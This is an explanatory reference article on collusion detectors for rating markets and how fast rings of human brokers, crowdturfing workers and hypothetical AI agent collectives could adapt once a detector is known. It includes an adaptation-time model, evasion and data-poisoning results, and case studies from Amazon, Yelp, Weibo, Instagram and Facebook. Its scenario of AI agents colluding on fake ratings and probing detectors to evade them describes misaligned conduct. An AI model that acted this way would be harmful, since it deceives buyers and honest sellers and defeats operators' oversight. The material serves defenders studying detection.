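# How quickly AI agent collectives could adapt to a known collusion detector

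## What a collusion detector is and how adaptation time is counted

Online marketplaces, review sites and social networks rank people and products partly by user ratings. Where a good rating brings work or money, some users trade ratings. A collusion ring is a group of accounts that agree to rate or endorse one another, or a paying client, regardless of merit. A collusion detector flags such groups using their ratings, timing, text, links between accounts or account data. Rings change their behaviour once they learn what gets them flagged, so every detector has a limited useful life. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now also buy and sell services and leave feedback, and they may be able to change their behaviour much faster than people can.

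Suppose that twenty agents offer translation work on a marketplace where ratings decide who gets the jobs. They agree that each will give top marks to the other nineteen, which produces 20 × 19 = 380 ratings, none of them based on finished work. A buyer who sorts by score sees these twenty first, above honest competitors with a few real reviews. The marketplace operator then switches on a detector, most of the twenty lose their ratings, and the ring starts looking for a way to trade ratings that the detector won't flag. Adaptation time runs from the detector's first effective use until the ring again achieves its purpose at an acceptable rate of loss, for example by winning the jobs while losing three accounts a month.

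Agents have a reason to fake ratings because honest ratings expose fraud fairly well. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, in which one deceptive principal secretly ran several of the sellers. Buyers driven by language models rated sellers after each purchase. Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations, while the fraudulent sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Those ratings came from buyers who had seen the car, whereas the twenty translators write their own ratings, which therefore give no such warning.

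The nearest real system is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. One registry gives each agent an identity and another stores feedback about it. Under *ERC-8004*, the client who leaves feedback can be a human or an agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback event on three chains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback records. The infrastructure company Quicknode (2026) still listed the standard as a draft that May, though the contracts were live on five chains.

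Agents can rate each other on ERC-8004, but so far they seldom do. In the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David mapped the feedback on Ethereum itself up to 9 June 2026. Ordinary external accounts had written most of it, ratings between agents were rare, and about 95% of registered agents had no clients. A person or a program may control an ordinary account, so the finding does not show which of them wrote the feedback. OB-David also thinks Ethereum's high fees make it unrepresentative. By the end of November 2026, the *Rating changes* page of the tracking site ASPERN showed 911,582 ratings, but they were still concentrated. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 217,859 of the 236,802 agents with any rating had exactly one rater. Nobody appears to have audited those counts. ERC-8004 is best treated as a place where software already produces ratings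 in bulk, and where the defender's problem already exists although an honest market has not yet developed.

In other designs, agents are more clearly the raters. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform on which agents look up the community's opinion of a data source, service or tool before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Chard tested Cairn's reputation engine in simulation against lying, collusion and camouflage. In camouflage, a ring adds honest-looking activity to hide its collusion.

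### The main families of detector

The simplest detectors measure reciprocity, the share of ratings that the rated party has returned. Among the twenty translators, all 380 ratings are returned. On a marketplace where some agents mostly buy and others mostly sell, honest ratings tend to go one way, so a cluster of mutual top marks stands out. The measure takes little computation, and an operator can explain it to an accused seller in one sentence. However, it also flags honest firms that trade with each other regularly, and it misses a ring's praise for an outside client who never rates anyone back.

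Synchrony detectors flag accounts that rate the same targets in the same hours, week after week, because such accounts are unlikely to be acting independently. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes suspicious similarity across accounts as the general basis for detecting coordinated campaigns. In a crude example from ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues traced twenty reviewer wallets on BNB Smart Chain to a single funder. Those wallets wrote 21,863 feedback records, 6,295 of them within one 24-hour window. Honest crowds also act in bursts, for instance after a product launch. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents with varied posting rhythms to get past older synchrony detectors, but this is a projection.

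A third approach treats the whole marketplace as a graph, with accounts as points and ratings as arrows, and searches for groups with far more arrows inside them than chance would produce. In a marketplace of 10,000 agents that each rate ten others at random, any twenty agents chosen in advance would have 380 × 10/9,999, or about 0.4, ratings among themselves on average. The ring has 380. The operator doesn't know which twenty agents to check, and there are far too many possible groups to check them all, so the software has to use shortcuts to find dense ones. Reviewers and the agents they rate can also be separate sets. Xiong and colleagues report one group on Ethereum with nine reviewers, three rated agents and 90 records, 70% of which repeated an earlier reviewer–agent pair. The other 27 records cover all 9 × 3 possible pairs, so every reviewer had rated every one of the three agents.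 A dense group can be innocent, since agents that work together on real projects will also rate one another often.

Text similarity detectors can turn each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flag pairs of reviews whose numbers are nearly the same. ERC-8004 feedback consists mostly of scores and short tags, so Xiong and colleagues measured repetition with entropy instead. They took the share p(x) of a reviewer group's records that used each score or tag pair x, computed H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and reported 2^H, the effective number of different values. A group that used eight tag pairs equally often would get 8. The twenty wallets on BNB Smart Chain got 6.0 for tag pairs and 3.6 for scores, over nearly 22,000 records. Repetition is weaker evidence of collusion among agents than among people, because agents built from a common template may well write similar reviews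 without colluding. The same study found 49,187 registered agents with one identical sentence as their description, presumably because somebody deployed them from a template.

Account data includes an account's age, internet address, means of payment and source of money. On a blockchain, the record of payments is public. Xiong and colleagues linked each reviewer wallet to the address that first sent it funds, grouped wallets with the same first funder, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared funder suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because a service that opens wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. When the researchers removed all feedback from flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left.

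A detector needs two error rates. The miss rate is the share of colluding accounts that it passes as honest, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest accounts that it flags. Computing either rate requires a set of accounts independently known to be honest or colluding, which a young agent market rarely has. Loosening the threshold to flag fewer honest accounts also makes it easier for colluding accounts to pass, so the threshold affects how much a colluding ring has to change before it passes again.

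### Four levels at which a ring can know a detector

A detector counts as known if the ring knows that it exists, which signals it uses, what it decides in each case, or the whole model. The ring adapts at quite different speeds depending on which of these it knows.

The least a ring can know about a detector is that it exists, and an operator reveals this by deleting accounts in public. The ring learns that something has changed, but little else. A ring of twenty translators that loses fourteen accounts overnight does not know whether the mutual ratings, the timing or a shared payment card led to the deletions.

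Knowing the signals narrows that down. This knowledge can come from a help page, a leak, a research paper or, on a blockchain, public code. The ERC-8004 feedback contract's one check against self-praise rejects ratings from an agent's owner or authorised operators. The rule is public and covers only the address that submits the rating, and Xiong and colleagues judge it trivial to bypass. They recommend adding a default filter to the standard that groups reviewers by shared funding. This filter would be far stronger than the present check, but its signal would also be public from the first day.

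The third level is knowledge of the detector's decisions. A ring has query access when it can obtain the detector's score or decision on any behaviour it chooses, whenever it wants and with little effort or expense. Ethereum's standard includes a function that returns the number of ratings and the average score for any agent, and it describes all reputation signals as a public good. An average score is not itself a verdict on collusion, but if a scoring service dropped flagged ratings and published the new average immediately, a ring could infer the verdicts by comparing the score before and after each rating. The main quantity to track at this level is feedback delay, the time between a behaviour and when the ring can tell whether the detector flagged it.

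At the fourth level, the ring has the whole model and can work out every decision in private, so the operator sees no trials. This probably defeats a detector that relies on habits the ring can drop without losing anything. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead publishes a rule that makes manipulation expensive. It rates a service provider for a particular buyer by following payments from the buyer to providers it already pays, then to other customers they share, and then to the new provider. An attacker who wants a high rating therefore has to spend money at businesses the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks against 813 buyers, manipulation cost about 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% under a standard similarity rule. Anduin ranks providers and does not flag rings, and its guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already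 pays. If that assumption holds, knowing the formula does not make the attack cheaper.

A ring doesn't have to reach these levels in order. It can learn the detector's decisions by trial and error without finding out which signal produced them, and rings outside the platform have usually had to work this way.

### The adversarial cycle at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) is the clearest early account of the whole contest, and it comes from inside a platform. It describes the software that checked every action on Facebook for abuse, about 25 billion checks a day by March 2011. The main targets were phishing and spam, but the paper also mentions fake accounts that befriended people or liked pages in large numbers to raise a page's reputation, which is collusion in the sense used here.

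Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. During Attack, nobody has noticed the abuse and it runs almost unhindered. During Detect, the platform has noticed and is building its response, for example by training a new model. Defense begins when the response makes the attack ineffective, and lasts until the attacker realises this. In Mutate, the attacker works out a way round, and the cycle starts again. They say the attacker controls Attack and Detect, and the defender controls Defense and Mutate. The attacker does the redesign in Mutate, but the defender's choice of signals determines how hard it will be. The defender tries to shorten Attack and Detect and to lengthen Defense and Mutate.

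Stein and colleagues give an example of the full cycle. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and Facebook filtered them by text and volume. The phishers then disguised the text and varied their channels. Facebook added spam reports from users and features based on internet addresses, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through botnets, networks of hijacked computers, and that particular attack ended. An attacker can change text with almost no effort or expense but must spend much more to get new internet addresses, so Stein and colleagues advise defenders to favour the signal that is more expensive to change, even when another separates good from bad more accurately.

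They advised lengthening Defense by hiding the response. For example, an attacker could still see the messages sent from a suspected phishing account, while the intended victims could not. They also mentioned subverting canaries, the test messages attackers use to check whether a block is in force.

They would give up some accuracy for speed, preferring a 2% false-alarm rate today, when an attack touches 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it touches 100,000. In a phishing attack that they chart hour by hour, detection came in hour 8, after the volume had grown steeply. Trading accuracy for speed suits phishing, which spreads from friend to friend. A rating ring grows more slowly, and a wrongly flagged seller may lose a livelihood, so a marketplace should give up less accuracy for speed.

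Adaptation time covers the last two phases, Defense and Mutate. It runs from when the response first works until the ring is operating again.

### A simple model of adaptation time

The model below is this reference's own. It splits the two phases into parts that a defender can estimate separately:

T = time to notice + r × (trial length + feedback delay) + time to spread the lesson + time to rebuild accounts

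r = max(r_min, n/k rounded up)

T is the adaptation time. Its first part, the time to notice, is Facebook's Defense phase, and the rest belongs to the Mutate phase. A trial is one attempt by the ring to learn whether the detector flags a changed behaviour. A round is a set of trials that the ring runs at the same time and whose results shape the next set. If the ring needs n trials and can run k at once, it needs at least n/k rounds. It also needs at least r_min rounds, however many accounts it has, because some trials are useful only after others have finished. For example, the ring has to learn that timing was the problem before it can usefully test smaller changes to timing.

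Once one part of the ring has found a behaviour that passes the detector, the rest must adopt it. In a human ring, this takes as long as the broker needs to instruct and check the workers. If agents run on a shared policy, meaning a learned way of behaving, their operator can copy the new policy to all of them at once, and the adoption time nearly vanishes. The final term is the time to replace lost accounts and give them a plausible history, which depends on what accounts cost on that platform.

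To illustrate the search term alone, r × (trial length + feedback delay), suppose n is 40, r_min is 4, and trial length and feedback delay add up to 14 days. These numbers are made up for the example and don't come from any platform.

| Who searches | Trials at once (k) | Rounds (r) | Length of a round | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human broker | 2 | 20 | 14 days | 280 days |
| Agents | 40 | 4 | 14 days | 56 days |
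| Agents with a one-minute query | 40 | 4 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Human broker with a one-minute query | 2 | 20 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |

Parallelism alone cuts the time here by a factor of five, from 280 days to 56. If the trials were independent, the agents could finish all 40 in one round, but they need at least four (r_min = 4). Running ten trials at once is enough to reach that minimum, since 40/10 = 4, so running more at once would save no time. A defender worried about a ring with thousands of agents should therefore ask how many dependent steps the search contains before asking how large the ring is.

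Feedback delay largely determines how long the search takes. Replacing the 14-day wait with a one-minute query shortens the search about 20,000 times for both the agents and the human broker, who then finishes in 20 minutes. The difference between people and agents shrinks to a quarter of an hour, which no platform would notice. The rest of T is the time needed to notice, spread the lesson and rebuild accounts.

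The one-minute figure assumes that a query removes both the time needed to run a trial and the wait for its result. If the detector assesses only a full week of real behaviour, each round still takes a week even when the ring gets the result immediately afterwards, so four rounds take 28 days. Detectors that need a long history therefore still provide some protection even if they return results immediately.

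The formula also makes other simplifying assumptions. It adds the terms as if each step had to finish before the next began, but a ring can prepare new accounts while it searches, which would make T shorter. It uses the same n for people and agents, which probably underestimates how long people take. It also assumes the detector doesn't change. If an operator changed the detector every 90 days, the changes would interrupt the broker's 280-day search three times, but a 56-day search could easily finish between changes.

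## How fast review brokers and paid crowds changed their methods

The human broker in the model took 280 days to search for a new method, but that figure rests on made-up inputs. Data from studies of actual fake-review markets can replace some of them. None of these studies measured how long a ring took to recover after a detector first became effective against it. They measured parts of that time, such as the wait before a deletion, and in a few cases their dates set an upper limit on how long a response took.

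### How a broker buys a review

Oak and Shafiq (2024), in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*, describe the market for paid reviews on Amazon. A seller who wants five-star reviews hires middlemen to find people who will write them. These middlemen, known in the trade as agents, are called brokers here to avoid confusion with AI agents. The broker advertises the product in a Facebook group. A reviewer who wants it buys it on Amazon at full price, so the review comes from a real customer, and sends the broker a screenshot of the order. Once the review is live, the reviewer sends a second screenshot. The seller checks it and refunds the price outside Amazon, for instance through PayPal, so the reviewer gets the product for free. The broker collects a commission of $4 or $5.

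In March 2022 Oak and Shafiq surveyed 74 people in this market, roughly half brokers and half reviewers. The brokers lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and worked for sellers in China, while the reviewers lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. Brokers work in teams, and only the team's administrator deals with the seller. Sellers therefore have to pass what they learn about Amazon's deletions to the administrator, who tells the brokers, who tell the reviewers. They do this mostly by chat message, though the researchers also found slide decks and training videos.

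Brokers commonly tell reviewers to wait 10 to 15 days after delivery before posting, so a single trial lasts about two weeks before Amazon has a review to judge. Earning a broker's trust takes longer. In a later survey, 13 brokers said they admitted a reviewer to their private groups only after a number of completed orders, usually three to five. If the reviewer completes those orders one after another, the waiting alone takes at least a month.

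The brokers' advice covered shopping behaviour before the purchase, payment, timing, the content of the review, the spread of purchases across sellers and the reviewer's account history. They agreed on little of it, and none of the eleven practices that Oak and Shafiq tabulate came from more than about a third of them. The brokers were answering an open question, which probably understates what they know, since people write down whatever comes to mind. Still, they seem to rely on rules of thumb. For example, 24 brokers had noticed that when a product lost reviews, the losses all fell on one type of account, and most brokers now preferred the other type. They had inferred this from scattered deletions and had no way to test it.

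Some reviewers also ignore instructions. Five said they wrote shorter reviews than the brokers wanted because they found it hard to invent enough praise. A broker who finds a better method still has to persuade hundreds of strangers to follow it.

### What brokers did after the 2022 lawsuit

In July 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that traded in reviews, and worked with Facebook to close the groups. Oak and Shafiq had already identified 156 active groups, and the lawsuit named 147 of them. By February 2023, either Facebook or the groups' own administrators had shut down 142 of the 147.

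The researchers surveyed brokers again in January 2023, giving the sample as 32 in one place and 34 in another. Twenty-six brokers kept backup channels with their reviewers on other messaging services. Eleven said that after losing a group, they contacted the reviewers, explained what had happened and moved them to a new group. One respondent had written a program to send those messages. Twenty-three brokers had seen sellers move to another marketplace after Amazon removed a product, and 12 had seen sellers reopen under a new store name.

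These answers describe what brokers did but not when. The survey took place about six months after the lawsuit, so any response that began after the lawsuit came within about six months of it. Some responses probably began earlier. One broker sent every reviewer backup contact details as soon as an order was confirmed, so that little time would be lost if a group was closed. In the model's terms, such a broker has done part of the rebuilding before the countermeasure arrives.

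Even so, the trade had not recovered. Traffic in one private chat that the researchers monitored had fallen from about 22 messages a day before the lawsuit to less than one. New groups had appeared but were quieter than the old ones. Three quarters of the reviewers in the first survey had found the market through targeted Facebook ads, but a backup channel on a messaging service reaches only people the broker already knows. Oak and Shafiq expected the supply of reviewers to dwindle and the market to shrink further, though they did not follow it long enough to find out.

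The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker than the 142 closed groups suggest, because brokers who moved to channels the researchers couldn't see would have looked the same as brokers who quit. The survey has the opposite bias. It probably missed brokers who had given up, which would make the trade look more adaptable than it was.

Brokers adopted ChatGPT quickly. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, and by the January survey, at most about two months later, 14 brokers were using it to write reviews or reword their advertisements. The program was free and saved them work from the first day. Oak and Shafiq did not test whether the generated reviews survived longer.

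Sellers could also respond without changing their methods. For six weeks in 2022, the researchers counted the reviews on 1,600 products taken from brokers' lists. In one charted case, Amazon removed many of a product's reviews in the second week, the seller bought more in the third, and Amazon removed the product in the fourth. The seller reacted in about a week, but only replaced the lost reviews and did nothing to protect the new ones from removal. A rating that recovers therefore doesn't by itself show that a ring has beaten the detector.

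### What a broker can learn from a deletion after 100 days

Amazon was slow to delete fake reviews, taking an average of about 100 days after they were posted, according to a study introduced in *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*. The study followed products from the request for fake reviews on Facebook to the deletion of those reviews on Amazon. The median was 53 days, so a minority of very late deletions pulled the average up.

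For that study, research assistants went into the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and recorded about 1,500 products. Half of the sellers recruited reviewers for six days or less, and the average campaign lasted 23 days. A typical seller had therefore finished buying reviews long before Amazon deleted the typical fake review. In the meantime, the product gained ratings, sales and a higher search position. Ratings and sales fell back within weeks of the campaign's end, but the search position held for at least two months.

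In the model, one round on Amazon takes roughly 65 days: 10 to 15 days of waiting plus a median of 53 days until deletion. A broker who needs 20 rounds, as in the earlier example, would search for about three and a half years. Using the 100-day average for deletion instead of the median, the search would take more than six years. The inputs come from two studies of the same market about two years apart, and the 20 rounds remain an assumption, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

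The signal is also noisy. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers were buying fake ones, but it also deleted 23% on comparable products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying any. Suppose one way of posting loses 43% of its reviews and another loses 23%. A broker would need about 86 reviews posted each way to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At an average product price of $33 and a commission of $4.42, those 172 reviews would cost around $6,400, and the broker would wait months for the result. Brokers plainly do not run such tests, and their rules of thumb are what one would expect without them.

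Delayed deletion of fake reviews makes it harder for the ring to learn, but on Amazon it also let sellers profit from the fraud, because they kept the sales made before the deletion. The delay would protect honest sellers only if fake reviews stopped counting towards ratings and search position while still visible.

### Verdicts that change later

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, sorts reviews into "Recommended" and "Not Recommended". It leaves the second kind out of a business's average rating but lets anyone read them. A broker can therefore look up Yelp's decision on each review, which is more than Amazon shows. To test how stable those decisions are, Amos, Maio and colleagues, in *Reviews in Motion*, took reviews that other researchers had collected in 2012 and looked up the same businesses in 2020. Yelp had changed its decision on 8.69% of the reviews present both times.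 Most changes favoured the reviewer. Yelp had moved 41.3% of the "Not Recommended" reviews to "Recommended", and 3.9% of the "Recommended" reviews to "Not Recommended".

Reversals of this kind can mislead a ring. If a review disappears and then comes back after the broker changes the instructions, the broker may credit the new instructions when Yelp had just learned more about the account. But such reversals are rare over the months that a broker might wait. Amos and colleagues also checked a larger set of Chicago reviews eight times in eleven months, and by their counts only about 4% of the reviews that started as "Not Recommended" changed status. A few changed as many as five times.

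Yelp's tendency to judge the reviewer rather than each review matters more for how fast a ring can learn. In the Chicago data, 1,175 authors had several reviews and at least one changed decision, and for 924 of them all their reviews ended up in the same class. A ring that tries ten styles of review from one account is therefore likely to get the same verdict on all ten. To run ten separate trials, it needs ten accounts, each with a history.

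The study doesn't show how fraudsters behaved, because Amos and colleagues tracked Yelp's decisions and did not know which reviews were fake.

### Paid reviewers who became easier to spot

Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Alfifi (2017), in *Behavioral Analysis of Review Fraud*, looked at how paid reviewers changed over time. From July to November 2016 they collected jobs from RapidWorkers, a site that offers small online tasks. The jobs paid for reviews of 100 Amazon products in total. They gathered the complete review histories of the 5,200 people who had reviewed those products. They labelled 625 fraudulent because each had reviewed at least two of the products, which an ordinary shopper would rarely do by chance. For comparison they used 2,800 people who had reviewed only one and had bought it on Amazon.

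Researchers measured how predictable each review's wording was. For every month from January 2015 to November 2016, they estimated the probability P(b) of each pair of neighbouring words b across all the reviews. They then calculated the cross entropy of each review, H = −(1/N) Σ log P(b), where N is the number of word pairs in the review. Reviews made up of common phrases have low cross entropy. Fraudulent reviewers and the comparison group scored almost the same in January 2015, but the fraudulent reviewers' scores then fell while the comparison group's stayed level. The fraudulent reviewers also repeated more of their own earlier wording than other reviewers did.

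A ring trying to escape a text-similarity detector would do the opposite. The most likely explanation is that people who write about products they have never used run out of things to say. But the sample may exaggerate the trend, because Kaghazgaran and colleagues could collect only reviews that were still on Amazon in 2016. If Amazon had already deleted the most repetitive older reviews, the remaining 2015 reviews would look more varied than that year's paid reviews really were. The researchers also did not compare behaviour before and after any change in Amazon's detector, so the two-year trend does not measure adaptation time.

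### Crowds that learn within a day

Crowdturfing means paying crowds of human workers to post fake reviews, likes or comments. The labour is far cheaper than in the Amazon trade, and the results come sooner. Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2012) studied two Chinese crowdturfing sites, Zhubajie and Sandaha, in *Serf and Turf*. A customer posts a campaign, the site passes the tasks to workers, and the workers send back links or screenshots as proof. The site acts as the broker and keeps 20% of the money. By September 2011 the two sites had handled about 79,000 campaigns and attracted some 180,000 worker accounts. Wang and colleagues put total spending at more than $4 million, although the amounts they list for the two sites add up to about $3.2 million. Most submissions paid 11 cents, and the top 5% of workers took 80% of the earnings.

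Workers on Zhubajie started quickly, and three quarters of campaigns received their first submission within 24 hours. Wang and colleagues also ran their own campaigns, advertising real shops on the microblogging site Weibo, in chat groups and on forums. On Weibo and the forums, workers sent in more than 80% of their submissions within an hour. A larger campaign asked for 300 Weibo posts and allowed only one per worker account. It received 191 on the first day and 13 more over the next three days, from which they estimated that Zhubajie had only about 200 active Weibo workers. A broker who has to retrain 200 people, most of them regulars, can spread a new method much faster than one who deals with occasional shoppers.

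Workers also got feedback quickly. In the researchers' campaigns, as was normal on Zhubajie, a worker earned nothing for a post that the target site deleted within 24 hours, so each worker had a reason to check the next day whether the post was still up. At one day per round, the 20-round search that would take a review broker years on Amazon would take about three weeks. This feedback was incomplete, because a post that lasts a day can still disappear later and the site may ban the account weeks afterwards. Nobody recorded whether workers used the feedback to search for safer methods.

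Some customers and workers appear to have changed sites. Earlier research had classed 41% of the tasks posted in 2010 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online jobs, as spam-related. Wang and colleagues found 12% there in October 2011, when Amazon was enforcing rules against such jobs, and between 70% and 95% on four less strict American sites. They concluded that the trade had moved. That is plausible, but the two Mechanical Turk figures come from different ways of classifying tasks, and nobody tracked individual workers or customers between sites.

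### Detectors that failed in simulation

In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues used records from the same two Chinese sites to build detectors. They found 34,505 Weibo accounts that had taken paid jobs. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of them, and the researchers trained several kinds of detector on the rest, using 35 measurements per account, such as the share of its posts that drew comments and the regularity of its posting times. The best detector classified 95% of accounts correctly. For workers who had completed more than 100 tasks, accuracy was 99%, with a miss rate of 1.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%.

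The researchers then simulated attacks on their own detectors by replacing some of the known workers' measurements with the typical values for ordinary users. When workers knew exactly which measurements to change, 20% to 50% of them could escape detection by changing one, depending on the detector, and 99% could escape by changing five. If all workers had to follow the same instructions, they needed to change 15. When the 15 were chosen at random, fewer than 40% escaped.

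The five-measurement result came from a program that could try, for each worker, as many as it needed of the 384,167 ways to choose one to five measurements out of 35. Wang and colleagues point out that a real worker could not do this, because it would mean setting up millions of profiles and waiting for Weibo to ban some of them. Workers who knew only how ordinary users behave did worse than those with full knowledge, but up to 98% of them got past the weakest of the four detectors by changing 15 measurements.

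Wang and colleagues also simulated data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a detector learns from. The crowdturfing sites could do this because the examples came from their own public records. In the simulation, when the sites added almost one ordinary account to those records for every real worker, the false-alarm rate rose by more than ten percentage points for two of the detectors and by less than five for the most resistant one. When the sites instead made all workers behave more like ordinary users, error rates rose by at most about four points.

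These results measure how vulnerable the detectors were. They don't show how fast workers adapt, because the workers' changes were simulated. The simulation also lets a worker alter each measurement independently and with equal ease, which real accounts don't allow. The only actual change by the other side that the paper mentions is that by late 2013 Zhubajie had begun to restrict its transaction records to verified active members. That would make training data harder to collect, but the site's reasons and the time it took to decide are unknown.

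### Slow adaptation under weak enforcement

People in these cases had little reason to get round a detector, so the cases don't prove that doing so takes months or years. In Oak and Shafiq's six-week count, nearly half of the products on the brokers' lists lost no reviews, and Amazon removed only 20 of the 1,600 products. The market study found no sign that Amazon banned sellers or lowered their products in search results for buying reviews. A seller who profits before the reviews are deleted and faces no penalty afterwards has nothing to gain from working hard to find a better method. On Weibo, about 2% of the worker accounts in the 2011 study had become inaccessible, presumably through bans.

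Review brokers reacted faster when enforcement hurt them. When Facebook deleted review groups in 2020, new ones soon appeared, although the researchers didn't report how many days this took. A defender who tightens a detector should therefore expect a ring to adapt faster than it did when enforcement wasn't hurting it. These findings may also be out of date, since the commentary on the market study warns that fraud research has a "finite shelf life" and most of the observations predate today's AI agents. None of the studies could compare rings under a new countermeasure with similar rings left alone, as a platform can by testing the countermeasure in an experiment.

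| Operation | Countermeasure | Observed response | Time taken | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon review brokers (Oak and Shafiq) | Lawsuit and closure of Facebook groups from July 2022 | Backup channels, new groups, stricter vetting; recruiting still weak | No measured duration; responses in place within six months, some probably earlier | Moderate: brokers' own accounts, plus counts of groups and a few monitored chats |
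| Amazon sellers (Oak and Shafiq) | Deletion of reviews | Purchase of replacement reviews | About a week in one charted case | Weak on speed: weekly counts, with no change of method shown |
| Facebook review groups, 2020 | Repeated deletion of groups | New groups | Short, but no measured duration | Moderate: daily counts for the groups that ranked highest in Facebook's search |
| Paid Amazon reviewers (Kaghazgaran and colleagues) | None studied | More repetitive language over 23 months | No measured adaptation time | Weak on adaptation: indirect labels, surviving reviews only |
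| Yelp reviewers (Amos and colleagues) | Yelp's filter | None studied; Yelp reversed some of its own decisions | No measured adaptation time | Strong on Yelp's decisions, none on fraudsters' behaviour |
| Spam jobs on Mechanical Turk (Wang and colleagues, *Serf and Turf*) | Rules against such jobs | Apparent move to less strict sites | No measured duration; the fall showed within about a year | Weak: different classification methods, no tracking of individuals |
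| Zhubajie (Wang and colleagues, *Man vs. Machine*) | None identified | Restricted access to transaction records | No measured duration; under way by late 2013 | Weak: a footnote, with no known motive |
| Weibo workers (Wang and colleagues, *Man vs. Machine*) | Experimental detectors, not in use on Weibo | Simulated evasion and poisoning only | No measured duration | Strong on vulnerability, none on speed |

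## What happened when platforms blocked, delayed or rate-limited paid engagement

Instagram ran an experiment with a control group in 2017. Facebook in 2016 and Twitter in 2013 changed their defences without a control group, while researchers were watching the sellers of fake engagement. The sellers on all three platforms were already partly automated. They used software to run thousands of customers' accounts or register new ones in bulk, but people wrote the software and decided when to change it. The sellers' reaction times should therefore fall between those of review brokers, who had to instruct strangers one at a time, and those of AI agents.

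### Blocking and delayed removal on Instagram

DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues studied services that sell likes and followers on Instagram in *Following Their Footsteps* (2018). Customers hand over their passwords, and the service's software acts from their accounts. Some services follow strangers in the hope of being followed back, which happened for 10% to 16% of follows in the researchers' tests. Others run a collusion ring in which customers' accounts like and follow one another. The largest ring, Hublaagram, had about a million customers over 90 days and took in nearly $900,000 a month by the researchers' estimate.

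Some of the researchers worked at Facebook, Instagram's owner, so the team could change how the platform treated these accounts. Their detector counted the likes and follows that came through the few hosting networks (blocks of internet addresses, each under one operator) that the services used, and set a daily limit for each account. Where honest users shared a hosting network with a service, only 1% of those users exceeded the limit. Instagram had other signals for recognising the services' customers, but the researchers avoided exposing those signals by not using them to trigger countermeasures.

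The researchers compared two responses to activity above the limit. Instagram either blocked the like or follow immediately, or accepted the follow and removed it a day later. Delayed removal was not technically possible for likes. The researchers divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, they applied blocking to one group and delayed removal to another, and left a third alone as a control.

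All the services reacted immediately to blocked follows. They cut each account's follows to below the limit and then kept testing where the limit was. DeKoven and colleagues concluded that software was doing this automatically, and they found block-detection code in a public version of one service's program. Only Hublaagram reacted to blocked likes, and it took about three weeks, perhaps because somebody first had to write the code to detect the blocks. No service reacted to delayed removal.

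The services might have missed a countermeasure that affected only a tenth of their customers, so the researchers extended the test to 90% of accounts. They used delayed removal for about a week, then switched to blocking. The services again reacted only to the blocking.

Both responses held follows to the same limit, so Instagram benefited about equally from each. Delayed removal left each fake follow visible for a day, while blocking led the services to evade the detector, at least for likes. Instagram kept blocking likes for some months after the experiment, and all the services eventually moved their likes to other hosting networks, which the detector did not cover. One service spread its traffic over a large set of proxies, computers that pass on traffic and hide where it came from. Neither response harmed honest users much. Only a handful complained, and staff handled those cases manually.

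Delayed removal may have done little harm to some customers, which would help explain why no service reacted. The follow-back services sell followers and also offer to cancel the customer's own follows afterwards. Instagram's removals did much the same for free, though the study doesn't report whether customers kept the followers they had gained in the meantime. This can't explain why Hublaagram didn't react either, because its customers lost the followers they had asked for.

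A one-day delay is also easy to discover. Any service that counted a customer's follows again two days later would have seen the loss. In 2017, the three services' software apparently checked only whether Instagram had accepted each request, so the experiment's result depended on that oversight. A ring of AI agents that routinely compared its results with its expectations would notice the loss within days.

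A few months later Hublaagram listed everything it sold as "out of stock", because it could no longer get likes past Instagram's blocks. DeKoven and colleagues don't explain what was stopping it by then, since its likes had already moved beyond their detector's reach. Another operation, which ran the franchises Instalex and Instazood, moved its follows back to the original hosting network, where Instagram was still deleting them after a day.

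### Seventy days of countermeasures at Facebook

According to CBS News, researchers told Facebook in May 2016 about collusion rings that traded likes on its site, then worked with the company on countermeasures. Each member gave the ring an access token, a digital key that lets an app act on a Facebook user's behalf. The ring used the token to like other members' posts, and the member received likes in return. The researchers had joined 22 rings with honeypot accounts, set up to observe them from inside. By asking for likes and recording who supplied them, they had identified just over a million members.

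The countermeasures began in August 2016, after about ten days of baseline measurements. The researchers tracked how many likes their honeypots received per request from two large rings, official-liker.net and hublaa.me.

| Day | Facebook's step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Cut the activity allowed per token by more than a factor of ten | official-liker.net fell from over 400 likes to under 200 by day 16, but was back at about 350 by day 23; no effect on hublaa.me |
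| 23 | Cancelled half of the tokens the honeypots had seen | official-liker.net fell from 350 to 275 and hublaa.me from 320 to 250; both recovered gradually over the next few days |
| 28 | Cancelled all tokens seen so far, then half of the newly seen ones each day | Both fell sharply; hublaa.me started to recover, while official-liker.net settled at about 100 |
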